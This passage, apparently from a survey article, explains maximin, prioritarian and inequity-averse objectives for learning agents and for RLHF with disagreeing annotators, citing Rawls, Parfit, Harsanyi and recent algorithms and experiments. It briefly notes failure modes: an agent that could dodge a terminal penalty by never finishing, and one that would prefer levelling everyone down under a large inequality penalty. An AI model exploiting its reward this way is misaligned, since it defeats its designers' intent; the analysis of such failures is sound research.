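# Building concern for the worst-off into learning agents: maximin, prioritarian and inequity-averse objectives

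## What it means to give a learning agent concern for the worst-off

A learning agent is a computer program that learns how to act by trying things out and adjusting to the rewards that follow. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that builds such agents. Their actions often affect several people, some of whom may end up much worse off than others. Maximin, prioritarian and inequity-averse objectives are three ways of making an agent's reward depend on those people's welfare. A maximin objective counts only the welfare of the worst-off person. A prioritarian objective counts everybody's welfare but gives extra weight to gains for the worse-off, and an inequity-averse one subtracts a penalty for gaps between people. The first two come from moral philosophy and welfare economics, where people debated them long before anyone tried using them to train machines.

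### Agents, rewards and the cost of helping

At each step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. Under a deterministic policy, the agent always takes the same action in the same situation, while under a stochastic one it draws the action at random with fixed probabilities. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

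Suppose the agent's actions affect several parties, meaning any persons or groups whose welfare enters the objective. The reward and the return each become a list with one entry per party, but training still needs a single number to maximize. A common choice is to add the entries together, and *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this as its starting point.

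Summing rewards across parties counts each unit equally, whoever receives it. Suppose an hour of the agent's time brings ten units to one party and one unit to another, who lives far away or is hard to treat. The policy with the highest sum spends every hour on the first party, so the second gets nothing, however badly off they are.

Siddique and colleagues found an extreme case of unequal outcomes in a simulated field where four crops, each with its own value and speed of regrowth, stand in for four parties. They first trained an agent to maximise the summed harvest using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It reached a total of 700.32, of which the most-harvested crop supplied 700.15 and the least-harvested 0.01. They then used PPO with a function that puts the heaviest weight on the lowest harvest. The total fell to 483.12, about 31 per cent less, and the minimum rose to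 52.12, though results varied widely between runs. With the same function, two other standard algorithms, A2C and DQN, reached minimums of only 0.00 and 0.05. So the choice of objective matters a great deal, but an agent may still fail to achieve what its objective rewards.

Helping can require a sacrifice in two senses, and one can occur without the other. In the first, the agent gives up some of its own task reward. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, built a small world with a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and earns the same reward for any fruit. The short agent can reach only shrubs, fails at 70 per cent of its attempts to grasp fruit, and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent can help by picking yellow fruit and dropping it for the short one, which takes time it could have spent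 eating. To increase the reward the tall agent gives up by helping, the experimenters put a fruitless desert between the red fruit and the yellow, since the agent earns nothing while crossing it. As the desert widened, agents whose reward included the other's welfare reduced their help less than agents with more self-interested rewards did.

In the second sense, total welfare falls so that someone badly off can rise. Help that lowers the agent's own reward need not lower total welfare, because the other party may gain more than the agent gives up. *Be Considerate* (2021) illustrates the difference with two agents that enter a workshop one after the other, each to build a box. A "caring coefficient" sets how much weight the first agent gives to the second agent's reward. At modest values, the first agent puts the key back where the second can find it, a small sacrifice that makes the second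 agent's task possible. At high values, it also hauls extra materials to the factory, although the second agent could have done this for the same or a smaller loss of reward. This extra help adds nothing to total welfare and may reduce it.

### Welfare functions

A welfare function W takes the list of all parties' utilities, u = (u₁, …, uₙ), and produces one number for the agent to maximise. A party's utility is its return, measured on a scale that allows comparison between parties. If chance affects the returns, the designer must decide whether to apply W to the parties' expected utilities (ex ante) or to their utilities in each outcome (ex post). The examples below involve no chance.

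The utilitarian function is the plain sum, W(u) = u₁ + … + uₙ. Dividing it by n gives the average, which ranks options identically when the number of parties is fixed. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that even using an unweighted average involves an ethical judgment about how value should be spread over a population, although it can look like a neutral choice.

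A prioritarian function applies the same function f to each utility and adds the results, so W(u) = f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ). The function f is increasing, so more welfare is always better, and concave, so each further unit adds less than the one before. A common family, for positive utilities, is f(u) = u^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), with f(u) = log u at ρ = 1. The priority parameter ρ sets how steeply the weight falls as a party becomes better off. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) describes a one-parameter family of this kind in which 0 gives the utilitarian sum, 1 gives Nash welfare (the product of the utilities) and infinity gives maximin.

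Maximin takes the lowest utility and ignores the rest: W(u) = min(u₁, …, uₙ). Leximin refines maximin by breaking ties. As Harsanyi (1975) describes it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, leximin compares two societies by their worst-off members, then by their second-worst-off if the worst-off are equal, and so on. The society with the higher utility at the first difference ranks higher. Leximin is strictly speaking a ranking and not a welfare function, because no formula can assign a single number to every list of real-valued utilities and preserve leximin's order, which makes it awkward to use in an agent that learns by maximising a number.

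Three policies for three parties show how far apart the verdicts can lie.

| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 20 | 41 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 14 | 14 | 32 | 4 |

Maximizing the sum selects A. Maximin selects B, and so does leximin, because no other policy ties with B on the worst-off party's outcome. Moving from A to B raises party 1 by 5 and lowers each of the others by 13, a net loss of 21. Maximin gives that loss no weight. Policy C goes only part of the way from A to B, and a prioritarian function with a moderate ρ can rank it above both.

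Economists have two standard tests for a welfare function, and neither determines which of these policies to choose. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other available option makes some party better off without making another worse off. All three policies are Pareto-optimal because switching from any one to another makes some party worse off. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates the test's limits with two agents whose Pareto-optimal returns run from (7, 2) through (6, 6) to (2, 7), so Pareto optimality does not guarantee any particular total or distribution.

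The Pigou-Dalton principle does concern distribution. It requires welfare to rise when utility is transferred without loss from a better-off party to a worse-off one, provided the amount is less than the gap between them. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this formally. If v and v′ are the same except that vᵢ = v′ᵢ + δ and vⱼ = v′ⱼ − δ, where v′ⱼ − v′ᵢ > δ > 0, then W(v) > W(v′). Under policy A, moving 5 units from party 2 to party 1 changes the list from (1, 20, 20) to (6, 15, 20). The sum is still 41, so the utilitarian function violates the principle. All prioritarian functions with a strictly concave f satisfy it.

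Plain maximin fails too. It counts the transfer just described as an improvement, but it ignores transfers that leave the worst-off party's outcome unchanged. It scores (1, 10, 20) and (1, 13, 17) the same, though the second results from a transfer to the middle party. It also scores (1, 20, 20) and (1, 20, 25) the same, though the second is better for one party and worse for none. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes both failures. Leximin fixes them by comparing the next-worst-off whenever the worst-off are tied, and so on up the list.

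The Pigou-Dalton principle covers only lossless transfers, so it does not resolve the harder cases where units are lost. Moving from A to C takes 12 units from the other two parties and gives 3 to party 1. Moving from C to B takes another 14 from them and gives party 1 another 2. Whether either exchange is worth making depends on how much priority the worst-off should have. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that maximising the sum can sacrifice some users to efficiency, while maximising the minimum often gives inefficient solutions overall.

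### Rawls's difference principle

Machine learning papers often call the maximin objective "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls, author of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Under Rawls's difference principle, social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This resembles maximizing min(u₁, …, uₙ), but the label fits only loosely because the principle and the objective differ in what they measure, whom they protect and what they apply to.

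Rawls's principle concerns primary goods, chiefly income, wealth and positions of power and responsibility, rather than utility. The least advantaged are a class, not simply the individuals who fare worst. Rawls first identified this class by the income and wealth of unskilled workers or by an income of half the median, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. A rich man in constant pain might have the lowest utility in his society without belonging to that class. Rawls left the care of people with serious disabilities to other principles.

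The principle also applies to economic institutions, and only once equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity are secure. *Why the Basic Structure?* explains that people acting within just institutions therefore need not try to benefit the worst-off as much as possible in every choice. Rawls had separate principles for individuals, including a duty of mutual aid and a duty not to injure the innocent, both listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*. An assistant deciding whom to help looks more like an individual acting within institutions than like an institution.

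The best-known objection comes from Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism. He imagined a doctor with one dose of antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi read Rawls's difference principle as concerned with the worst-off individual, and concluded that it gives the dose to the cancer patient. The example works against maximin over utilities because, if the cancer patient remains the worst-off whoever gets the dose, a tiny gain to that patient outweighs any gain to the other. The objection therefore applies fully to an agent whose reward includes a minimum over individual utilities. It is much weaker against Rawls's own principle, which is about the economic prospects of a class and was never a rule for treating individual patients.

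Rawls's justification for the difference principle does not automatically carry over to an agent that maximises a minimum either. Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and on one line of argument they would choose by a maximin rule, as though they would end up in the worst place. But Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called the criterion for fair distribution and the rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things". He later accepted that the choice rule alone could not establish the difference principle, because a society could guarantee everyone a decent minimum and maximise average utility above it, so that the worst place would hold no grave risk. His main argument came to rest on reciprocity among people who cooperate, with equal division as the benchmark, as Otsuka (2025) brings out in *Reciprocity,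 Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. The formula for a minimum does not refer to cooperation or to an equal share. Boyer (2024), in *On The Univocity of Rawls's Difference Principle*, also argues for keeping the difference principle, maximin and leximin distinct.

### Priority and equality

The prioritarian objective takes its name from the Priority View, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in a 1991 lecture. Parfit (1995) wrote in *Equality or Priority?* that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Utilitarians also tend to favour the badly off, but because such people are usually easier to help. For example, a little money does more for someone who has none. The Priority View gives the badly off priority even when they are harder to help, and these are the people an agent maximising the plain sum would neglect.

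For the same reason, Parfit insisted that the units in these examples are benefits, not resources, so a rise from 99 to 100 is as large a benefit as a rise from 9 to 10. A good measure of utility already accounts for the fact that money matters less to the rich. The curve in f therefore expresses a further moral claim, that equal benefits count for more when they go to people with lower utility.

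On this view, how badly off a person is does not depend on how well off others are. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived below. Similarly, a benefit to a badly-off person matters just as much if nobody else is better off. The formula reflects this because the term f(uᵢ) contains only party i's utility. The view that inequality is bad in itself is different, because it concerns how people's levels compare.

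The two views often agree. Parfit compared two worlds. In the first, half the people have a welfare level of 100 and half have 200, and neither half knows the other exists. In the second, everyone has 140. An egalitarian may prefer the second because it has no inequality. A prioritarian may also prefer it, because the people who gain were worse off.

The Priority View and the view that inequality is bad in itself differ on levelling down. Suppose policy C gives utilities of (4, 14, 14), and a disaster cuts parties 2 and 3 to 4 each. All three are now equal, but party 1 has gained nothing. If inequality is bad in itself, this is in one respect an improvement. Parfit, who named the levelling down objection, thought many people would find this absurd. He also gave a harsher example, that blinding the sighted without helping the blind would be in one way better. On the Priority View, nothing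 about the disaster is good, because f is increasing and every lost unit lowers the score. Leximin also ranks the outcome after the disaster as worse. Plain maximin ranks the two outcomes equally, because the minimum is 4 in both.

Most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality, so they can condemn levelling down all things considered. Parfit granted this but objected that they must still find something good in it. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* maintains that egalitarians can resist the objection without abandoning or seriously revising their view. Another possible reply is that inequality harms the people at the bottom, so levelling down does benefit someone. *Another Defence of the Priority View* rejects this reply, arguing that before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, it was not bad for Europeans if people in America, whom they knew nothing about, were better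 off. Egalitarians who object to inequality only when someone has wrongfully caused it avoid the objection, but they must accept that inequality due to nature or chance is not bad in itself.

Whether a learning agent treats levelling down as better overall, or only as better in one way, depends on the size of a coefficient. Let the objective be the sum of utilities minus λ times the sum of the gaps between each pair of parties. Policy C has a sum of 32 and gaps of 20, so it scores 32 − 20λ, and the levelled-down list (4, 4, 4) scores 12. At λ = 0.5, the agent still scores higher by leaving parties 2 and 3 alone, although removing the gaps would offset half of what they would lose. If λ is above 1 and these are the only two options, the agent scores higher by bringing about the disaster.

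## Maximin rewards in reinforcement learning

The most direct way to give a learning agent a maximin objective is to have it maximise the smallest expected return. Let Jᵢ(π) be the return that party i can expect when the agent follows policy π. The problem is then:

maximise over π: min(J₁(π), …, Jₙ(π))

This is an ex ante objective, because it averages each party's return over random outcomes before taking the minimum. Standard reinforcement learning methods cannot solve it directly, although it looks only slightly different from the usual problem.

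### Why value iteration fails

Value iteration, the textbook method, works out a value v(s) for each state s, which is the best return the agent can expect from that state onwards. It does so by applying the Bellman equation over and over:

v(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The equation works because a return is a sum of rewards. Rewards the agent has already collected add the same amount to every option it has now, so it can ignore them.

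A minimum does not split up in this way. Suppose an agent acts twice and each time can give one unit to either of two parties. Helping each party once gives both a return of 1. But if the agent's reward at each step is the smaller of the two parties' rewards, every action gives a reward of 0 and the agent learns nothing. Taking the minimum at the end of the episode avoids this, but then the best action depends on what each party has already received. In an example from Siddique and colleagues, two parties have received 10 and 2 so far, and the agent can add one unit to either total. Under a welfare function that favours the worse-off party, the agent should help the second. Had the totals been 2 and 10, it should help the first, even if its surroundings looked the same. Siddique and colleagues therefore include the running totals in the state and reward the agent at each step with the change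 in welfare. These rewards add up to the welfare of the final totals, apart from a constant, so an ordinary algorithm can maximise them.

However, that remedy maximises an ex post objective, the average across episodes of the smallest return any party receives. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two parties receives 10 units. Each party expects 5, so the smallest expected return is 5, but one party always receives nothing, so the expected minimum is 0. The expected minimum can never exceed the smallest expected return and, as in this example, can be much lower.

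### The linear programme

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, solved the ex ante problem by describing policies differently. They replaced the policy with its state-action visitation frequencies. The frequency d(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. Party i's expected return is then the sum of d(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions, where rᵢ is that party's reward. This sum is linear in d, so the whole problem becomes a linear programme:

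maximise c, subject to

- Σ d(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) ≥ c for every party i
- Σ d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a) for every state s′
- d(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

The number c is a lower bound on every party's return, so maximising it makes it equal to the lowest return. The second condition requires the visits to each state to equal the probability μ of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Dividing each d(s, a) by the total for its state gives a policy, which may be stochastic.

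*Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* had already used linear programming to maximise the performance of the worst-performing agent, and also offered a more scalable method based on a two-player game. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) extends the approach to other welfare criteria, which can be optimised with convex programmes over the same frequencies under suitable conditions. But these programmes require the designer to know the transition probabilities and rewards in advance, and a learning agent usually has to discover them.

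### The dual problem and its adversary

Every linear programme has a dual, a second linear programme with the same optimal value. Here the dual has a value v(s) for each state and a non-negative weight wᵢ for each party, and the weights add up to 1.

minimise Σ μ(s) v(s) over w and v, subject to

- v(s) ≥ Σ wᵢ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state and action

When the weights are fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the weighted sum of the parties' rewards as the single reward. Let L(w) be the highest weighted return that any policy can achieve. The dual problem is to find the weights that minimize L(w). It resembles a game in which an adversary chooses the weights and the agent replies with its best policy for them. Heavy weight on a party who is easy to help would let the agent score highly, so the adversary shifts weight towards parties who are hard to help.

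A weighted average of returns is never lower than the lowest return in it, so for any weights w, L(w) is at least as large as the best achievable minimum. The two are equal when the adversary chooses the weights optimally. Park and colleagues proved that L is convex, so an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce L will not get stuck at a local minimum above the global one. The agent can also estimate L(w) by trial and error, so it doesn't need a model of its environment.

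### One state, three actions

Finding the right value does not guarantee finding the right policy. Park and colleagues showed this using a problem with one state, two parties and three actions. The actions give the parties rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), respectively. The agent acts forever with discount factor γ, so a steady reward of x per step produces a return of x/(1 − γ), or 10x at γ = 0.9.

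Let the adversary put weight w on the first party and 1 − w on the second. The three actions then have weighted rewards of 3w, 3(1 − w) and 1. The agent takes the largest of these, and the adversary minimizes it by choosing w = ½, where the first two actions score 1.5 and the third scores 1. The dual solution is therefore equal weights and a value of 15, which is the best achievable minimum.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would then act greedily, taking whichever action scores highest under these weights. The first two actions tie. If the agent always takes the first, the returns are (30, 0), and if it always takes the second, they are (0, 30), so one party gets nothing either way. Always taking the third action would give both parties 10, but that action scores lowest under the weights.

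| Policy | Party 1's expected return | Party 2's expected return | Minimum | Weighted return at w = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 30 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Always the second action | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Always the third action | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First or second, half the time each | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The optimal policy chooses the first or second action with equal probability at every step, although each choice leaves one party with nothing for that step. Solving the linear programme gives this mixture because it optimises the frequencies directly. The dual weights alone do not determine the mixture, because every mixture of the first two actions has the same weighted return.

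### How an entropy term recovers the mixture

Park and colleagues broke the tie with entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choice is. In each state, they added the policy's entropy, multiplied by a small positive number τ, to the reward. The best policy for given weights is then unique. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's weighted value. Tied actions are therefore equally likely, and worse actions are less likely.

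In the one-state example, the first two actions each have probability 1/(2 + exp(−1/(2τ))). At τ = 1 this is 0.38, which leaves 0.23 for the third action and gives each party an expected return of 13.8. At τ = 0.1 the three probabilities are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and each party's expected return is 14.98. As τ approaches zero, the policy approaches the exact half-and-half mixture of the first two actions.

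The method also works when the right mixture is uneven. Suppose two actions have rewards (4, 0) and (0, 2). Equalising the parties' returns means taking the first action one third of the time. Without the entropy term, the two actions tie again at the adversary's optimal weights, and choosing each half the time would be wrong. With the entropy term, the adversary's best weights shift slightly away from the tie, just enough to give the first action a probability of exactly one third.

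### Experiments

To use this without a model, Park and colleagues alternate two steps. First, a neural network learns action values for the current weighted reward plus the entropy term. Then the algorithm adjusts the weights. There is no formula for the slope of L, so the algorithm estimates the downhill direction by making 20 copies of the network, training each briefly on slightly different weights and fitting a linear function to the results.

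The experiments compared this method with two versions of DQN, one trained on the average reward and the other aimed at the expected minimum. The "parties" were species, roads and types of object, not people.

In a maze with one object of the first type and three of the second, the new method collected 0.96 and 2.88 on average. Averaging collected 0.76 and 2.56, and the expected-minimum version only 0.64 and 0.60, because its learning signal stayed at zero until an episode included both types. An agent can collect everything in this maze, so the test shows better learning but doesn't require sacrificing any of the total. A simulation of sea otters and their prey did require it. Averaging produced returns of 4 and 87 there, while the new method produced 27 and 38, which raised the minimum by 23 and lowered the total from 91 to 65.

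The third test was a traffic junction where four times as many cars arrived from the north and south as from the east and west. Each road's return was negative and fell further as its waiting time increased. The worst road scored −1,455 under the new method, −1,837 under the expected-minimum version and −2,397 under averaging. The learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. When the experimenters held the weights equal, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened, which suggests that the learned weights produced much of the improvement.

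### Faster methods since 2024

Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, kept the game between agent and adversary but made it much cheaper to solve. In their algorithm, ERAM, both players move a little at a time. The agent takes a PPO step on the current weighted reward, and the adversary then sets each new weight in proportion to

wᵢ^β exp(−(1 − β) Jᵢ / κ)

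The adversary increases the weights of parties with low returns. The number β, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old weight carries over, and κ sets the size of an entropy bonus that encourages the adversary to spread its weights. A variant called ARAM gives more weight to parties whose rewards tend to rise and fall with those of the party currently worst off.

The table gives the return of the worst-off road or lane in three traffic tasks, where numbers closer to zero are better. The parties are four roads in Base-4 and Asym-4, and sixteen lanes in Asym-16. GGF-PPO trains at each update on whichever party is doing worst, and GGF-DQN optimizes the expected minimum return.

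| Method | Base-4 | Asym-4 | Asym-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1,160 | −2,696 | −15,043 |
| ERAM | −1,387 | −2,732 | −17,334 |
| Park and colleagues | −1,681 | −3,510 | −23,663 |
| GGF-PPO | −1,731 | −3,501 | −21,663 |
| GGF-DQN | −1,838 | −3,053 | −17,792 |
| DQN on the average | −2,774 | −4,245 | −27,499 |

ARAM improved on the 2024 method by 23 to 36 per cent. On Base-4, ERAM trained in 111 minutes instead of 346 and used 13,704 network parameters per weight update instead of 274,084. The 2024 method did worse than GGF-DQN on both Asym tasks, although GGF-DQN optimises the wrong objective. Evidently, a method with the exact objective can still do worse if it optimises that objective poorly.

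The adversary's entropy bonus also changes the objective. When the adversary responds optimally to a list of returns, the result is −κ log Σ exp(−Jᵢ/κ), a smoothed version of the minimum that gives every party some weight. This formula ranks lists of returns exactly as the sum of −exp(−Jᵢ/κ) does. Apart from the bonus for a random policy, ERAM therefore maximises a prioritarian objective over expected returns, which approaches maximin as κ shrinks.

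Byeon and colleagues proved that ERAM's policy converges in problems small enough to list every state in a table. The guarantee for the 2024 method covers only an average over the course of training, and its values oscillated in their tests. But the new proof requires κ to be very large. In the one-state example with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, κ must be at least about 23 million, while no return can exceed 30. With a bonus that large, the adversary keeps the weights almost equal whatever the returns are, so the objective is nearly a plain average. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and in small random problems ERAM quickly approached the equilibrium of the game without bonuses. However, when κ is small enough for the objective to stay close to maximin, only experiments support convergence.

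Other recent work concerns the data an agent needs. *FairDICE* (2025) learns from a fixed dataset, without further trial and error, but it covers sums of strictly concave functions of the returns, such as Nash welfare, and not the minimum. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, worked out how much data an agent needs to find a near-optimal policy for every possible weighting of the rewards at once. If the agent knows the rewards and can sample any action in any state, the amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of reward functions, up to a limit that depends on the number of states. The adversary in a maximin problem searches over these same weightings, so adding parties should require little extra data, though the agent would still have to work out how to mix the policies.

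### Adding the worst-off party to the agent's own reward

The methods so far count only the parties' returns, but an agent often has a task of its own. *Be Considerate* proposes a reward that combines the two. During the episode, the agent receives its own task reward, multiplied by a coefficient c₁. When it finishes, it also receives

γ × min over i of (cᵢ Eᵢ)

where Eᵢ is the return party i can expect from the situation the agent leaves behind, and cᵢ is the agent's caring coefficient for that party. The other parties act only after the agent has finished.

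Because the coefficients are inside the minimum, they affect who counts as worst-off, sometimes in the wrong direction. Suppose two parties expect returns of 8 and 10. With both coefficients at 1, the first party counts as worst-off. Raising its coefficient to 2, to show it more concern, turns its 8 into 16, so the agent works for the second party instead. A coefficient of 0 is worse, because it holds the minimum at 0 and the agent gains nothing by helping anyone. With negative returns the effect reverses, and a higher coefficient gives a party more influence. The experiments in *Be Considerate* used mostly negative rewards, but a designer applying the formula to a task with positive rewards would need to put a single coefficient outside the minimum.

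Those experiments tested related rewards, but not this one. The closest reward was based on the worst case among several possible future returns. In a small grid where several agents wanted to play with the same doll, an agent rewarded for the average future return left the doll close to most of the others, while an agent rewarded for the worst case left it where the longest distance any of them had to travel was as short as possible.

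In another experiment, the minimum excluded the agent's own return. Two agents worked at the same time in the workshop with a single key, and the first cared about the second's reward. Because there was only one other agent, the minimum over the others was that agent's return. At coefficients below about 0.011, the first agent kept the key, and the two scored −24 and −123. At higher coefficients up to 1, it returned the key, and they scored −25 and −33. Above 1, it let the second agent go first, and they scored −33 and −25. This last change affected neither the total nor the lowest score, but it made the first agent the worse-off of the two.

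Another problem is that the agent receives this reward only when it finishes. If the others' expected returns are negative, it can avoid the penalty by never finishing. *Be Considerate* proves that this cannot happen with its average-based reward when there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and at least one policy is certain to finish.

### Paying a team by its weakest member

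Maximin can also apply to a whole team of learners. In *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member*, Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2022) had four agents gather food in a room, where they could hand it to each other. The researchers gave all four agents the score of whichever had gathered least. For comparison, they also gave every agent the team's average score or its highest score. They trained some teams by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and others by a genetic algorithm, which copies and mutates the more successful agents. They repeated each experiment 40 times.

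Rewarding agents according to the weakest member's result produced the most equal shares. When a single policy controlled all four agents, or when the team consisted of four identical copies, the total amount of food did not differ significantly from the total when rewards were based on the average. But this task made equality easy to achieve, because the agents had the same abilities and food filled the room, so none had to give up much for the weakest to do well. A team with one slow or badly placed member would be a harder test.

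With Q-learning, teams of four independent learners gathered less than centrally controlled ones under all three reward schemes. Basing the reward on the weakest member poses a particular problem for an independent learner, because its own foraging changes its reward only if it is the weakest or helps whoever is.

### Agents that sanction themselves

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, added maximin as a correction to a self-interested reward. In their simulation, each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Agents can eat berries or throw them to one another. After each action, a maximin agent checks whether the lowest well-being in the group has risen, fallen or stayed the same. It then adds a positive, negative or zero sanction, respectively, to its ordinary reward and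 learns from the total.

Utilitarian agents do the same with total well-being, and egalitarian agents with the sum of everyone's distances from the average. A fourth type, called PriENE, averages the sanctions from all three principles. Egoistic agents receive no sanctions. Woodgate and Ajmeri ran each society for 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps and reported these preliminary averages, with inequality measured by the Gini index (0 means perfect equality).

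| Society | Inequality | Fewest berries | Most berries | Total berries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 0.43 | 2.06 | 35.48 | 69.12 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 42.90 | 77.14 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 37.95 | 79.51 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 29.28 | 65.82 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 35.00 | 78.64 |

The maximin sanction raised the worst-off agent's average only from 2.06 berries to 2.09. The egalitarian sanction raised it to 3.23, but the total fell below the egoistic society's. With PriENE, the worst-off agent averaged 2.81 and the total was close to the highest. Oddly, the maximin society, not the utilitarian one, had the highest total.

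One likely reason for the weak maximin result is that most actions do not affect the worst-off agent, so the sanction is usually zero. The egalitarian measure can change whenever anyone gains or loses, which gives an agent more to learn from. The sanctions also depend only on the direction of a change, so a large gift to the worst-off agent is rewarded no more than a small one. An agent that maximises the total of these sanctions is therefore not maximising the minimum, even though they are based on a maximin principle.

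## Maximin training of language models on people who disagree

In the mazes and traffic simulations above, the environment specified each party's reward. Developers of language models instead have to estimate how much people value an answer from the choices people make, and the result depends on how the developers combine the choices of people who disagree.

### How one reward model averages groups by size

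The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, which gives them a reference model. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score r. The fit usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, under which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

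1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's policy π to maximise

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the reference model π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

The averaging happens in the second step. Suppose 80 per cent of the choices come from people who prefer A nine times in ten, and the other 20 per cent from people who prefer B nine times in ten. In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent, of the comparisons. The best-fitting scores put A about 1.05 above B, although neither group has that preference. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) that, in general, the pooled fit reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data.

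The third step turns the average into something close to majority rule. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the optimal policy gives A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.05/β)). This probability is 74 per cent at β = 1 and 99.997 per cent at β = 0.1, where the minority almost never gets the answer it prefers.

Pooling doesn't maximise total welfare either. Suppose A is worth 1 unit more than B to each person in an 80 per cent majority, and 5 units less than B to everyone else. B has the higher total. But the Bradley-Terry formula turns a gap of 1 into a 73 per cent preference for A, and a gap of 5 into a 99 per cent preference for B. A therefore wins 59 per cent of the pooled comparisons and gets the higher score. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) that pooled choice frequencies need not show average utilities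 when people's preferences differ.

The weights are also shares of the data, which may differ from shares of the public. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that if the annotators are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the policy optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes the averaging itself as unfair to minorities and reports that learning separate rewards for each group narrowed the gaps between groups in a controlled experiment.

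### A lower bound on a group's loss

Chakraborty and colleagues also worked out how much a group must lose. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between two scores on that group's own objective, which is its expected reward minus the KL penalty. One is the score of a policy trained for that group alone, and the other is the score of the policy trained on pooled choices. Their argument gives

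gap ≥ λ ε² (1 − η)² / (64 β² L D²)

Here η is the group's share of the data, and λ, L and D are constants that describe the policy and the reward model's features. The number ε measures how distinctive the group is. It is the distance between the group's preferences and those of some other group j, minus the largest distance between j and any of the remaining groups. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them. The published theorem has ε(1 − η) without the squares, but they belong there because the proof bounds a squared distance. They make the bound weaker, since ε and 1 − η are at most 1.

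The bound grows when the group's preferences are more unusual and when its share is smaller. It also grows when β is smaller, because the policy then follows the pooled reward further. In the example above, ε is 0.8, and the factor ε²(1 − η)² is 0.41 for the minority and 0.026 for the majority, so the minority's guaranteed loss is 16 times as large.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it compares the pooled policy with one tailored to a single group. When two groups want different answers to the same prompt, any policy that treats them alike, including a maximin policy, must fall short of that standard for at least one of them. A maximin objective can change how the shortfall is divided between them.

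### The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm

MaxMin-RLHF replaces the pooled reward with one reward rᵤ for each group u and maximises

min over u of E[rᵤ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The groups need no labels. The algorithm finds them by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing who belongs together and refitting a model to each guess:

1. Start with one reward model per group, for a number of groups chosen in advance.
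2. For each annotator, work out how probable that person's actual choices are under each reward model, and assign the person to the model that makes them most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit converges.
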